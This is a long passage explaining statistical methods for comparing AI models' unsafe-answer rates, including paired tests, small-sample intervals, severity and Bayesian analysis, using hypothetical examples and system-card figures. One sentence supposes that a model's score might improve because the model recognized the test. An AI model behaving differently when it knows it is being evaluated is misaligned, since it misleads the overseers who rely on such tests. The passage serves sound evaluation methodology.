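In Example B, the new model was unsafe on 24 prompts and the old model on 20. The models again disagreed on 28 prompts, but only the new model was unsafe on 16 of them and only the old model on the other 12. A 16 to 12 split is ordinary for 28 coin tosses.

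| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the unsafe rate | −2.4 points | +0.8 points |
| Unpaired standard error | 1.35 points | 1.30 points |
| Unpaired p-value | 0.075 | 0.54 |
| Paired standard error | 1.05 points | 1.06 points |
| Paired 95% interval | −4.5 to −0.3 points | −1.3 to +2.9 points |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.036 | 0.57 |

The new model could still be worse despite the large p-value, because the interval includes a rise of 2.9 points, which would take the unsafe rate from 4.0% to 6.9%.

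### Graded scores and the permutation test

For scores on a scale, such as a judge's rating of harm from 0 to 10, the paired standard error works if there are enough prompts, but McNemar's test doesn't. A permutation test is an alternative that doesn't assume a normal curve.

A paired permutation test assumes that if the two models behave alike, the labels "old" and "new" on each prompt's two scores are interchangeable. Swapping the labels on a prompt reverses the sign of its difference. The analyst randomly chooses which prompts' labels to swap, recalculates the average difference across all prompts, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled averages at least as far from zero as the real one.

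With a very small test, the analyst can check every possible combination of swaps. Suppose that a judge rates both models on seven scenarios, and that the new model's rating minus the old one's is −3, −2, −2, −1, −1, −1 and +1. The total is −9. Of the 2⁷, or 128, ways to assign the signs, 10 give a total of −9 or lower, or of +9 or higher, so the p-value is 10/128, or 0.078. Counting only which model did better in each scenario, as McNemar's test would, gives 0.125. The permutation test gives a lower p-value because it also uses the sizes of the differences, and the one scenario in which the new model did worse had one of the smallest.

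When every difference is −1, 0 or +1, the permutation test gives the same answer as the exact McNemar test. The analyst also has to choose the right unit to shuffle. In Anthropic's AI-graded behavior audit, roughly two conversations came from each scenario description, so an analyst should average the scores of conversations that share a description and then swap the model labels for the whole description.

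### Small tests and rare failures

Apart from the exact tests, the calculations so far rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept methods based on this theorem for tests with thousands of questions, but argue against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred, where evaluators following Miller's recommendations would still use them.

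Their main experiment used simulated tests, so they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They calculated intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

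With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Intervals from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test's results thousands of times, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Both methods gave intervals of zero width for scores of 0% and 100%. On a 20-question tool-use test of real models, some intervals again had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

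The 92.5% figure, already short of 95%, is an average over true rates from 0 to 1, but safety tests usually deal with rates near the bottom of that range, where coverage can be much lower. If a model's true unsafe rate is 1%, a test of 100 independent prompts has a 37% chance of finding no failures. The usual interval is then zero to zero and misses the true rate. Across all possible results, the interval labeled 95% contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

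The number of failures therefore matters at least as much as the number of prompts. In Example A, with 30 failures, the Wilson interval for the old model is 4.2% to 8.4%, close to the usual interval of 3.9% to 8.1%. Even a large evaluation can have too few failures in each policy area for the usual interval to be reliable when the developer reports a separate score for each area.

Bowyer and colleagues compare three alternatives for a single score.

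The **Wilson interval** drops the assumption that the observed rate is the right one to use for the standard error. It contains every true rate *θ* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *θ* itself would imply:

|observed rate − *θ*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*θ*(1 − *θ*)/*n*)

With no failures in 100 prompts, the solution runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The **Clopper-Pearson interval** uses exact probabilities instead of a normal curve. Its upper limit is the true rate at which a count at or below the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the true rate at which a count at or above the observed one would have that probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is often wider than necessary.

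The **beta-binomial interval** is Bayesian and starts with all failure rates from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After *f* failures in *n* prompts, the updated distribution of the rate is beta with parameters 1 + *f* and 1 + *n* − *f*, and the interval is its middle 95%.

| 95% interval for the unsafe rate | 0 failures in 100 | 0 failures in 500 | 5 failures in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0.13% to 1.87% |
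| Wilson | 0% to 3.70% | 0% to 0.76% | 0.43% to 2.32% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 3.62% | 0% to 0.74% | 0.33% to 2.32% |
| Beta-binomial | 0.03% to 3.59% | 0.01% to 0.73% | 0.44% to 2.31% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the beta-binomial interval. In their simulations, both contained the true rate close to 95% of the time on average, even with very few questions. For the model with a 1% unsafe rate and 100 prompts, however, both contain the true rate about 92% of the time, and the Clopper-Pearson interval does so about 98% of the time. A developer mainly worried about understating a rare danger might reasonably prefer Clopper-Pearson, though the choice among these three intervals matters much less than avoiding the usual formula.

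When Bowyer and colleagues simulated separate questions for each model, the usual interval for the difference also contained the true value far less often than it should have in small tests. Replacing the normal curve with Student's *t*-distribution, a common correction for small samples, improved the coverage but made the intervals too wide to be useful. In their paired simulations, only the Bayesian intervals had adequate coverage in small tests, and coverage for all the others was well below the intended level. The intervals in Examples A and B are based on 500 prompts and 28 disagreements, so they should be adequate, though their endpoints are less exact than the decimals suggest.

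### When a model never fails

A test with no failures still puts a limit on the true rate. If each prompt has an independent probability *θ* of an unsafe answer, the probability of no failures in *n* prompts is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *θ*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *θ*, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 500 prompts, the true unsafe rate could be as high as 0.6%. A model with that rate would get a perfect score about one time in twenty and give about 6,000 unsafe answers per million similar requests. The upper limits in the table are slightly higher because a two-sided interval allows 2.5% for error at each end, while the rule of three allows 5% at one end.

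The rule assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 500 prompts came from ten jailbreak templates and carried only as much information as 46 independent prompts, a perfect score would not rule out a failure rate above 6%.

Anthropic's election integrity test includes 300 harmful prompts. In the September 2026 card, Mythos 5.1 has a harmless rate of 99.67%, or one failure in 300, with a margin of 0.66 points. The top of that interval is 100.33%, which is impossible. The four earlier models in the same table have scores of 100% with no margin, although by the rule of three each could have a true unsafe rate of up to 1%. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had scored 99.33% in the July card, or two failures in 300. New random answers could easily account for the change, as could an update to the evaluation. In either case, the model's perfect score in September was poor evidence that its true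 unsafe rate was zero.

### Comparing a few failures with none

Suppose that the old model fails on 5 of 500 prompts and the new model on none of another 500. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts from separate samples, does not justify reporting that the developer has eliminated the problem.

The test takes the total number of failures as given. There were 5 among the 1,000 answers, and if the two models are equally safe, those failures could have landed anywhere. The probability that all 5 landed among the old model's 500 answers is

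(500/1000) × (499/999) × (498/998) × (497/997) × (496/996) = 0.031

A result of 5 to 0 in favor of the old model would have been equally surprising, so the two-sided p-value is 0.062, which is not significant at the 5% level. With 6 failures against none, the p-value is 0.031, which is significant.

Using the same prompts for both models would hardly help here. If one model never fails, there are no prompts on which both fail, so there is almost no shared noise to remove. The exact McNemar test gives p-values of 0.063 for 5 failures against none and 0.031 for 6 against none.

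Fisher's test is conservative, as Bowyer and colleagues also point out. With five or fewer failures in total, the difference cannot be significant at the 5% level, however unevenly the failures are split between the models. If both models had a true unsafe rate of 0.5%, two tests of 500 prompts would usually produce five or fewer failures in total, and Fisher's test would give a false positive only about 1% of the time. Less conservative methods can give a different result. In 1998 the statistician Robert Newcombe proposed an interval that combines the two Wilson intervals. For 5 failures against none, it runs from 0.05 to 2.3 percentage points, which just excludes zero. It should matter little which side of the significance threshold such a result falls on.

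Two hidden-instruction attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Assuming 2,800 attempts on each model, the test gives a p-value of about 0.45, so Anthropic was right to attribute the difference to noise.

### Testing a pair of published scores

Readers can use a calculator to test one of the main safety results in the September card. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had an unsafe rate of 5.33%, which is 1.67 points higher than Opus 5's 3.66%. Anthropic gives margins of 0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and 0.16 points for Opus 5.

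The margins look like the half-widths of 95% intervals. The election test offers a check, because the usual formula for one failure in 300 gives a 95% margin of 0.65 points, almost exactly the 0.66 that Anthropic prints. Independent margins combine in the same way as standard errors:

√(0.73² + 0.16²) = 0.75

The 95% interval for the rise is therefore 0.9 to 2.4 points. Dividing its half-width, 0.75, by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.38 points, so the z-score is 4.4 and the p-value is about 0.00001. If the printed margins were single standard errors, the z-score would be 2.2 and the p-value 0.025, so the rise would be significant either way.

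This is an unpaired test because the card gives no results for individual prompts. A paired test would probably be only a little more precise. Almost all the uncertainty comes from Fable 5.1's score, whose margin is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's. If every answer were independent, the two margins would correspond to about 3,600 answers from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5.

Clustering is a more serious concern, because the prompts in the test's seven languages may be translations of one another. If the margins don't account for this, a correction as large as the one for MGSM, a translated math test, would lower the z-score to 2.3 and raise the p-value to 0.02. The rise would stop being statistically significant only if the correct margins were more than 2.2 times as wide as the reported ones, which is possible but would take strong clustering.

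The same table also gives scores for the two models on the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Fable 5.1 was safer than Opus 5 there, although it was less safe without a system prompt. Its harmless rate was 99.53% (± 0.08%), compared with 98.54% (± 0.14%) for Opus 5. The unsafe rate was therefore 0.47% for Fable 5.1 and 1.46% for Opus 5, a difference of 0.99 points with a 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.2 points. These scores reflect the system prompt as well as the model, but the difference is again far larger than chance would produce, given the printed margins.

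## Severity: what a result entitles one to claim

In Example A, the paired test gave a p-value of 0.036, so the developer can reject the hypothesis that the two models' unsafe rates are equal. But the developer may want to make a stronger claim, for example that the unsafe rate fell by more than a point. In Example B, the developer wants to claim that the rate did not rise by enough to matter. A p-value for equal rates supports neither claim, because it is calculated only for a change of zero.

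The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos have proposed a measure called severity, which works for a change of any size. Severity is the probability that, if a claim were false, the test would have given a result less favorable to it than the one observed. It is the central idea of error statistics, a philosophy of statistics that judges evidence by how often the method behind it would lead to error. Mayo and Spanos write about scientific testing in general, and nobody appears to have published severity figures for AI safety scores, so the figures here for the two examples are a new application of their formulas.

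### From Popper and Neyman to severity

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued that an observation supports a theory only if it comes from a severe test, a serious attempt to prove the theory wrong. He did not think that surviving such a test made a theory reliable. As Mayo and Spanos (2006) summarize his position in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a theory that survives may be true, but its record is only a report of past performance.

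The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to calculate a test's chances of error. In their 1933 method, the analyst fixes a cut-off in advance, rejects the hypothesis if the result is beyond it, and otherwise accepts the hypothesis. A good cut-off rarely rejects a true hypothesis and often rejects a false one. Neyman saw the method as a rule of behavior, justified because people who follow it will seldom be wrong in the long run.

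That justification suits a factory that inspects thousands of shipments, but a developer wants to know about one particular model. Mayo and Spanos illustrate the difference with a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. They trust the score because this student would almost certainly have scored lower without mastering the material, rather than because passing everyone with such a score is rarely a mistake.

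Neyman made a similar point in a 1955 reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, calling it "dangerous" to treat a hypothesis as confirmed just because a test had failed to reject it. If the test had little chance of detecting an important departure from the hypothesis, the failure to reject it meant very little. The situation was "radically different" if that chance was above 95%.

Neyman relied on power, which is the same for every non-significant result. Mayo and Spanos use an example to show why that is too crude. In it, the average of 100 measurements has a standard error of 0.2. The null hypothesis is that the true mean is at most 12, and the test rejects it if the observed mean is above about 12.4. The power to detect a true mean of 12.2 is only 0.17, so by Neyman's reasoning no non-significant result could be good evidence that the true mean is below 12.2.

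An observed mean of 11.8 is better evidence that the true mean is at most 12.2 than an observed mean of 12.39 is. If the true mean were 12.2, the test would give a result above 11.8 about 98% of the time and above 12.39 only 17% of the time. These percentages are the severities with which that claim passes the test, given each result.

### The two conditions

Mayo and Spanos say that a claim passes a severe test if it meets two conditions:

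- The data agree with the claim.
- If the claim were false, the test would very probably have given a result that agreed with it less well.

A test can easily produce results that agree with a false claim. For example, the results from five easy prompts will agree with the claim that a new model is no worse than the old one, even if it is worse.

*Error Statistics* (Mayo and Spanos, 2011) illustrates the second condition with George, who weighs himself on several scales before and after a trip to Paris. None of the scales registers a change, although they all respond when he picks up a potato weighing a tenth of a pound. This is good evidence that George gained almost nothing, because at least one scale would have registered a larger gain. If the scales had been stuck, they would have shown no change however much he had gained, so the readings would not have been evidence about his weight.

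Severity therefore depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same result from the same test can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. Mayo and Spanos's weak severity principle is that data are not good evidence for a claim if the test had little chance of showing the claim was false even if it was. Their full principle adds that data are good evidence for a claim to the extent that the claim has passed a severe test. The weak principle is much harder to dispute, and it is enough to undermine many claims that a new model is "no worse".

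Both principles depend on results that the test could have given but didn't. They therefore conflict with the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept and under which only the observed result is relevant.

### How to calculate severity

The observed change in the unsafe rate roughly follows a normal curve centered on the true change, with the standard error as its standard deviation. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *z*.

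After a significant fall, the developer may claim that the true rate fell by more than *c* points. A less favorable result would be a smaller observed fall, so the severity is the probability of a smaller fall than the one observed if the true fall were only *c*:

SEV(fell by more than *c*) = Φ((observed fall − *c*) / SE)

After a non-significant rise, the developer may claim that the true rate rose by no more than *c* points. A less favorable result would be a larger observed rise, so the severity is the probability of a larger rise than the one observed if the true rise were *c*:

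SEV(rose by no more than *c*) = Φ((*c* − observed rise) / SE)

If the second claim is false, the true rise could be any amount above *c*, but the formula uses *c* because this is the hardest case to detect. A larger true rise would make a less favorable result more likely, so the calculated severity is the lowest possible. The same reasoning applies to the first formula. Both formulas assume that the standard error doesn't depend on the true change, which is accurate enough for changes of a few points.

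### Example A: how far did the rate fall?

The unsafe rate in Example A fell by 2.4 points, with a paired standard error of 1.05. For the claim that it fell by more than 1 point, the severity is Φ(1.4/1.05), or 0.91. The table gives the severity for falls of other sizes, along with the test's power at the usual 5% level.

| *c*, in points | Severity of "fell by more than *c*" | Power: chance of a significant fall if the true fall were *c* |
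|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 48% |
| 2.4 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 81% |

The developer has good evidence that the unsafe rate fell, and fairly good evidence that it fell by more than 1 point. The evidence for a fall of more than 2 points is weak, because if the true fall were exactly 2 points, the developer would still observe a fall of at least 2.4 points 35% of the time.

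The claim that the true fall is larger than the observed fall always has a severity of 0.5. An announcement that the new model "reduces unsafe answers by 2.4 points" gives the best single estimate, but the true fall could just as easily be smaller. Mayo (2022), in *A statistically significant result indicates H’ (μ > μ’) when POW(μ’) is low*, recommends reporting a lower limit instead of the observed effect. At a severity of 0.95, the developer could claim a fall of more than 0.7 points. Mayo suggests that people who find such limits too cautious should at least subtract one standard error from the observed effect, which would allow a claim of more than 1.3 points at a severity of 0.84.

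Severity is easy to confuse with three other quantities, one of which is the p-value. The 0.99 in the top row is one minus the one-sided p-value, which is half the two-sided p-value of 0.023 from the paired standard error. The exact coin-toss calculation for McNemar's test gives 0.98. But the p-value concerns only whether there was any fall, while severity can be calculated for a fall of any size.

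As the table shows, power rises and severity falls as the size of the fall in question increases. The test is more likely to detect a true fall of 3 points than a true fall of 1 point, but a significant result is much better evidence that the fall was more than 1 point than that it was more than 3. Mayo and Spanos compare this to fishing with a fine net. If the net can catch one-inch guppies, catching a fish is poor evidence that the fish is nine inches long.

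Severity, like a p-value, is not the probability that the claim is true. A severity of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance that the rate fell by more than a point, because that chance also depends on how plausible such a fall was before the test.

### The objection from small samples

*Inflated Effect Sizes and Underpowered Tests* (Rochefort-Maranda, 2017) argues that severity is unreliable when power is low. An underpowered test can reach significance only if the observed effect is large, usually much larger than the true effect. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Because severity depends on the observed effect, Rochefort-Maranda concludes that severity will be too high as well.

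The paper's example compares two simulated groups of ten observations. The true difference between their means is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 6. By chance, the observed difference is 4.25, with a p-value of 0.036. The claim that the true difference is more than 0.1 is false, but it passes with a severity of 0.961.

Spanos (2022), in *Severity and Trustworthy Evidence*, replies that this sample was a "bad draw". It has a downward trend, which the statistical model does not allow for, and ten observations are too few to check a model's assumptions properly. Spanos puts the minimum at about 40. Adding one observation raised the p-value to 0.067, and the result remained non-significant at every sample size up to 18. Spanos also calculates that the claim that the true difference is more than 4.25 has a severity of only 0.5, so the severity assessment never supported the inflated estimate.

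The argument about bad draws is not fully convincing, because Rochefort-Maranda's program generated data that met the assumptions by design, and chance sometimes produces misleading samples. Mayo's better answer is that any method with a known error rate will sometimes support a false claim. In this example, the false claim would reach a severity of 0.961 in slightly fewer than 4% of repeated experiments, which is about the rate that figure implies. The objection is stronger when people hear only about significant results, because that selection lowers the true severity.

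Spanos's requirement that the statistical model be valid matters for safety tests because prompts often share templates, so their results can be correlated. If this clustering doubled the variance of the difference in Example A, the severity of "fell" would drop from 0.99 to 0.95, and that of "fell by more than 1 point" from 0.91 to 0.83. A developer who ignored the clustering would report the higher figures and see no sign that they were wrong.

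### Ms Rosy and the missing regression

Mayo and Spanos invent a character called Ms Rosy to show what can go wrong after a non-significant result. She observes a mean of 12.3 in the test with a standard error of 0.2. This is below the cut-off of 12.4, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that the true mean is at most 12. She concludes that if the true mean is above 12 at all, it is no higher than 12.1.

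If the true mean were 12.1, the observed mean would be one standard error above it. The test would give a higher result only 16% of the time, so Ms Rosy's claim passes with a severity of 0.16. A result at least as reassuring as this one would occur the other 84% of the time. The same data are excellent evidence for the more modest claim that the true mean is at most 13, which passes with a severity above 0.999.

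Mayo and Spanos call Ms Rosy's mistake a fallacy of acceptance. It is particularly tempting when the null hypothesis is good news, such as no added risk. The developer in Example B is in this position. The unsafe rate rose by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.06, so the rise was not significant. The developer could accurately report "no significant regression", but many readers would take this to mean that the new model is no worse.

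| *c*, in points | Severity of "rose by no more than *c*" | Power: chance of a significant rise if the true rise were *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 81% |

The claim that the rate did not rise at all has a severity of only 0.22. The claim that it rose by no more than 1 point has a severity of only about 0.57, because if the true rate had risen by a full point, the test would still have given a result at least this reassuring 43% of the time. At a severity of 0.95, the developer can rule out only a rise of more than 2.5 points, which would take the unsafe rate from 4.0% to above 6.5%.

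So "no significant regression" is not evidence that there was no regression, and the test in Example B could hardly have provided any. Even if the two models had given the same number of unsafe answers, the claim that the regression was no more than 1 point would have had a severity of only 0.83. To reach 0.95, the new model would have needed about four fewer unsafe answers than the old one.

A smaller test would rule out even less. With 125 prompts and the same unsafe rates, the old model would give 5 unsafe answers and the new model 6. The difference would again not be significant, but at a severity of 0.95 the developer could rule out only rises of more than 4.3 points.

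The same problem can arise with the word "comparable" in Anthropic's September 2026 card. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model scored 6 points higher than Mythos 5, and each score had a margin of error of 14 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The claim that the new model's true rate of appropriate responses is no more than 5 points lower then has a severity of only 0.86. At a severity of 0.95, the scores rule out only a drop of more than about 11 points. Results for individual conversations might allow a more precise comparison, but the card's figures do not justify much confidence that the new model is no worse.

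Mayo and Spanos recommend adding to the usual test report a statement of what the test probed poorly. For Example B, the report might read: "We found no significant rise. The results are good evidence against a rise of more than 2.5 points, but not against a rise of 1 point."

### Is severity just a confidence bound?

*Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (Cella and Martin, 2023) shows that the severity of a claim equals one minus the one-sided p-value for the opposite claim. The limit at a severity of 0.95 is therefore the same as a one-sided 95% confidence bound, an equivalence Mayo accepts. In Example B, the upper bound for the rise is 2.5 points.

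Mayo and Spanos reply that an interval uses a single confidence level and treats all the values inside it alike. The 95% interval for the fall in Example A includes 3 points, but the claim that the fall is more than 3 points has a severity of only 0.28. Mayo and Spanos acknowledge that their analysis amounts to a series of intervals at different confidence levels.

The objection is therefore correct about the mathematics, but severity is still useful because the calculation starts from the claim someone wants to make. A reader can calculate severity from any published 95% interval for a difference, since the interval's width gives the standard error. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1's unsafe rate was 1.67 points higher than Opus 5's, with a standard error of 0.38. Assuming that Anthropic's printed margins are right, the claim that the true rate is more than 1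 point higher has a severity of 0.96, which is more informative than "significantly worse".

Cella and Martin raise a more serious objection. After a non-significant result, an analyst who uses severity makes new claims that the original test was not designed for, without adjusting for the extra chances of error. Suppose a developer always reports a lower limit after a significant rise and an upper limit after a non-significant one, both at 0.95. The developer can be wrong in either direction, so the error rate of the whole procedure can approach 10%. Testing and reporting at 0.975 in each direction would reduce it to 5%.

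Cella and Martin propose a measure of support that controls the error rate for all such claims together. For a normal curve like the one in these examples, the measure is zero when the severity is 0.5 or less, and otherwise twice the severity minus one. In Example B, the support for "no more than 1 point" would be 0.15 instead of 0.57, and support would reach 0.95 only for "no more than 2.9 points". This scale may be better for the public, since readers could easily mistake a severity of 0.57 for moderate support when it is almost none.

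### Large tests and small differences

A significant result from a very large test can lead to a different error, which Mayo and Spanos call a fallacy of rejection. Some researchers regard a significant result as stronger evidence of an important effect when it comes from a larger sample, even though smaller differences become significant as the sample grows.

Suppose two developers each find a fall in the unsafe rate that is just significant at the 5% level, one with 500 prompts and the other with 50,000. If the results vary from prompt to prompt as they do in Example A, the observed falls would be about 2.1 and 0.21 points. The claim that the rate fell by more than half a point has a severity of 0.93 in the small test and less than 0.01 in the large one, although the p-values are the same. The large test is still better, because it measures the fall much more precisely.

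*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, by the Carnegie Mellon University philosopher Clark Glymour, questions how severity behaves as samples grow. The power to detect any fixed difference approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the cut-off stays in place while the expected result moves away from it. Severity uses the observed result instead of a fixed cut-off, and Glymour proves that it is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample.

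The proof assumes that the true value is exactly the one named in the claim. The table below gives the median severity for the claim "fell by more than 1 point" over repeated tests, for each of three possible true falls. It again assumes that results vary as they do in Example A.

| True fall | 500 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 0.68 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |
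| exactly 1 point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 points | 0.32 | 0.07 | below 0.01 |

As the test gets larger, the severity for the claim that the true fall is more than 1 point approaches 1 if the claim is true and 0 if the true fall is less than 1 point. If the true fall is exactly 1 point, the claim is false, but its severity keeps varying over the whole range from 0 to 1 and reaches 0.95 in 5% of tests of any size. A p-value behaves the same way when the null hypothesis is true.

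Glymour suggests requiring a higher severity as the sample grows, so that even this 5% eventually disappears. This would make sense for someone who wanted a rule certain to be right with unlimited data. A developer with a few thousand prompts has little reason to worry about a true change that exactly equals the stated figure, though a change close to that figure also needs a very large test to settle.

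### From a lower score to "better aligned"

Mayo and Spanos also warn against inferring a broader theory from a statistical claim. Blood samples may show that the average concentration of lead is above 12 without establishing where the lead came from. They cite a complaint by the psychologist Paul Meehl about researchers who treat a result significant at the 0.001 level as support of about 0.999 for the theory that predicted it. Other theories may have predicted the same result.

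Developers make this mistake when they go from "the unsafe rate fell" to "the model is better aligned". In Example A, the first claim has a severity of 0.99, but that figure doesn't apply to the second. To assess the second claim's severity, one would have to know how often the test would show such a large fall if the new model were not better aligned. That might happen often, for example if the developer had trained the new model on similar prompts or if the model recognized the test. More prompts of the same kind would strengthen the evidence for the first claim but not for the second.

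*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review of 210 safety benchmarks, found that 81% covered only risks defined in advance, such as toxic language or known jailbreaks. A better score on such a benchmark does not establish that a model is "better aligned", because that claim also covers behavior nobody has thought to test. The review adds that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

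One reason is that 79% of the benchmarks reduced safety to pass or fail, so a mild lapse counted the same as a dangerous one. Suppose 2 of the old model's 30 unsafe answers in Example A contained usable instructions for a weapon, compared with 6 of the new model's 18. The unsafe rate would have fallen while the number of the most dangerous answers tripled. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) studies this problem for factual errors in open-weight models, using "severity" in its everyday sense of how bad an error is. It finds that the distribution of severity contains information that the error rate does not. Among 11 models with a standard dense architecture, the larger ones tended to have heavier tails, so very serious errors were more prominent among their mistakes.

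Mayo and Spanos favor breaking a broad claim into smaller ones and testing each for a specific way it could be wrong. A developer who wants to call a model better aligned could check whether the unsafe rate also fell on prompts written after training, whether the model still answers harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, and whether it behaves equally well during long tasks with tools. Each claim would have its own severity. With only the 500 prompts in Example A, the developer can say that the new model gives fewer unsafe answers to prompts of that kind.

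## Bayesian and decision-based alternatives

Most readers of Example B would like to know how likely it is that the new model is worse. Bayesian statistics gives this probability, unlike a p-value or a severity, but it requires a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible unsafe rate was before the test. Decision analysis combines this probability with how bad each possible mistake would be to determine whether the developer should release the model or wait.

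### The probability that the new model is worse

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the prior probability of each possible rate by its likelihood, the probability of the observed score if that were the true rate. Rescaling these products so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

The simplest prior is the uniform one behind the beta-binomial interval, which treats every rate as equally plausible. In Example B, the old model's 20 unsafe answers in 500 give a beta distribution with parameters 21 and 481, and the new model's 24 give one with parameters 25 and 477. Bowyer and colleagues compare two models by drawing thousands of random rates from each distribution and counting how often one model's rate is higher. If the two rates are independent, the new model's rate is higher in about 73% of the draws for Example B.

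The probability of 0.73 is consistent with the p-value of 0.57 because they measure different things. A p-value of 0.57 means that equally safe models would often produce a gap at least this large. The 0.73 is the probability of a rise given these scores. The prior probability was 0.50, so the results from the 500 prompts increased it only modestly.

Treating the two rates as independent ignores the pairing. A uniform prior over the four cells of the paired table accounts for the pairing and raises the probability in Example B to 0.77. In Example A, the probability that the new model is safer is 0.96 with independent rates and 0.99 with pairing.

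The same posterior gives a 0.56 probability that the unsafe rate in Example B rose by no more than 1 point, almost the same as the severity of 0.57 for that claim. With a flat prior and a fixed number of prompts, the two methods usually agree closely. Their results differ more when the prior is informative or when the developer decides during the test how long to continue.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a package called evalstats, uses error-based methods rather than Bayesian ones. It acknowledges, however, that Bayesian probabilities are closer to what practitioners mistakenly take confidence intervals to mean.

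### Choosing a prior

A uniform prior treats a 90% unsafe rate as just as plausible as a 4% one, which is unrealistic. With 500 prompts this hardly matters, because the prior has the same effect as adding one safe and one unsafe answer to each model's results. Bowyer and colleagues prefer such broad priors because they let the data determine the result. A more informative prior can give narrower intervals, but they warn that the choice of prior may be arbitrary and introduce bias.

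*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends mildly informative priors that the data can easily override, rather than a uniform prior. Evaluators usually know something from earlier models and similar tests, so a uniform prior is often hard to defend.

If the unsafe rate rarely moved by more than a percentage point between earlier releases, a reasonable prior for the change is a normal distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Combining this prior with the paired result from Example B gives a probability of 0.63 that the new model is worse. The prior pulls the estimate toward no change because the 500 prompts provide less information about the change than the earlier releases do.

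### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each made the data:

BF₁₀ = P(data | H₁) / P(data | H₀)

Multiplying the prior odds of H₁ against H₀ by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) reproduces a conventional scale on which a factor of 1 to 3 is "anecdotal" evidence, 3 to 10 moderate, 10 to 30 strong and above 100 extreme. A factor below 1 favors H₀ as strongly as its inverse would favor H₁, so a Bayes factor can support the claim that two rates are equal.

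The hypothesis that the rates differ yields no predictions until the analyst specifies how large the difference might be. The table shows the Bayes factors for both examples under three such specifications.

| What "the rates differ" means | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's rate could be anything from 0% to 100% | 6 to 1 for equal rates | 25 to 1 for equal rates |
| When the models disagree, the share of cases that go against the new model could be anything from 0% to 100% | 3 to 1 for different rates | 3 to 1 for equal rates |
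| The change follows a normal curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point | 2.5 to 1 for different rates | 1.2 to 1 for equal rates |

The prior in the first row is the most misleading, although it looks the most neutral. It spreads probability over unrealistic pairs of rates, such as 60% and 15%, so it gives a low probability to the scores that actually occurred. The Bayes factor then favors equal rates by default, even in Example A, where the difference was significant in the paired test. This is a form of the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox, in which a significance test rejects a hypothesis that the Bayes factor supports.

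A developer who wants to call two models "the same" could choose the first row and report strong evidence of equality in Example B. But with uniform priors and no special weight on exact equality, the same scores give a 44% chance that the unsafe rate rose by more than one percentage point. The third row is much closer to what evaluators know about successive models, and it shows that the test in Example B barely distinguishes the two hypotheses.

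### Sharing information across tests

System cards often divide a safety test into many small policy areas. A hierarchical model is a compromise between estimating each area separately, which gives noisy results, and combining them all, which hides their differences. It assumes that the areas' rates come from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data.

Suppose that the 500 prompts in Example B cover 20 areas with 25 prompts each, and that the new model gave 4 unsafe answers in one area, a rate of 16%. Its overall rate is 4.8%. If the other areas are fairly alike, the model might give the overall rate as much weight as 75 prompts. The estimate for this area would then be

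(0.048 × 75 + 4) / (75 + 25) = 7.6%

If the areas varied widely, the overall rate might count for only as much as 5 prompts, and the estimate would be 14.1%. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for this movement toward the average. It protects against overreacting to a chance cluster of failures, but it can also understate a real problem confined to one area, so a developer should publish the raw counts as well.

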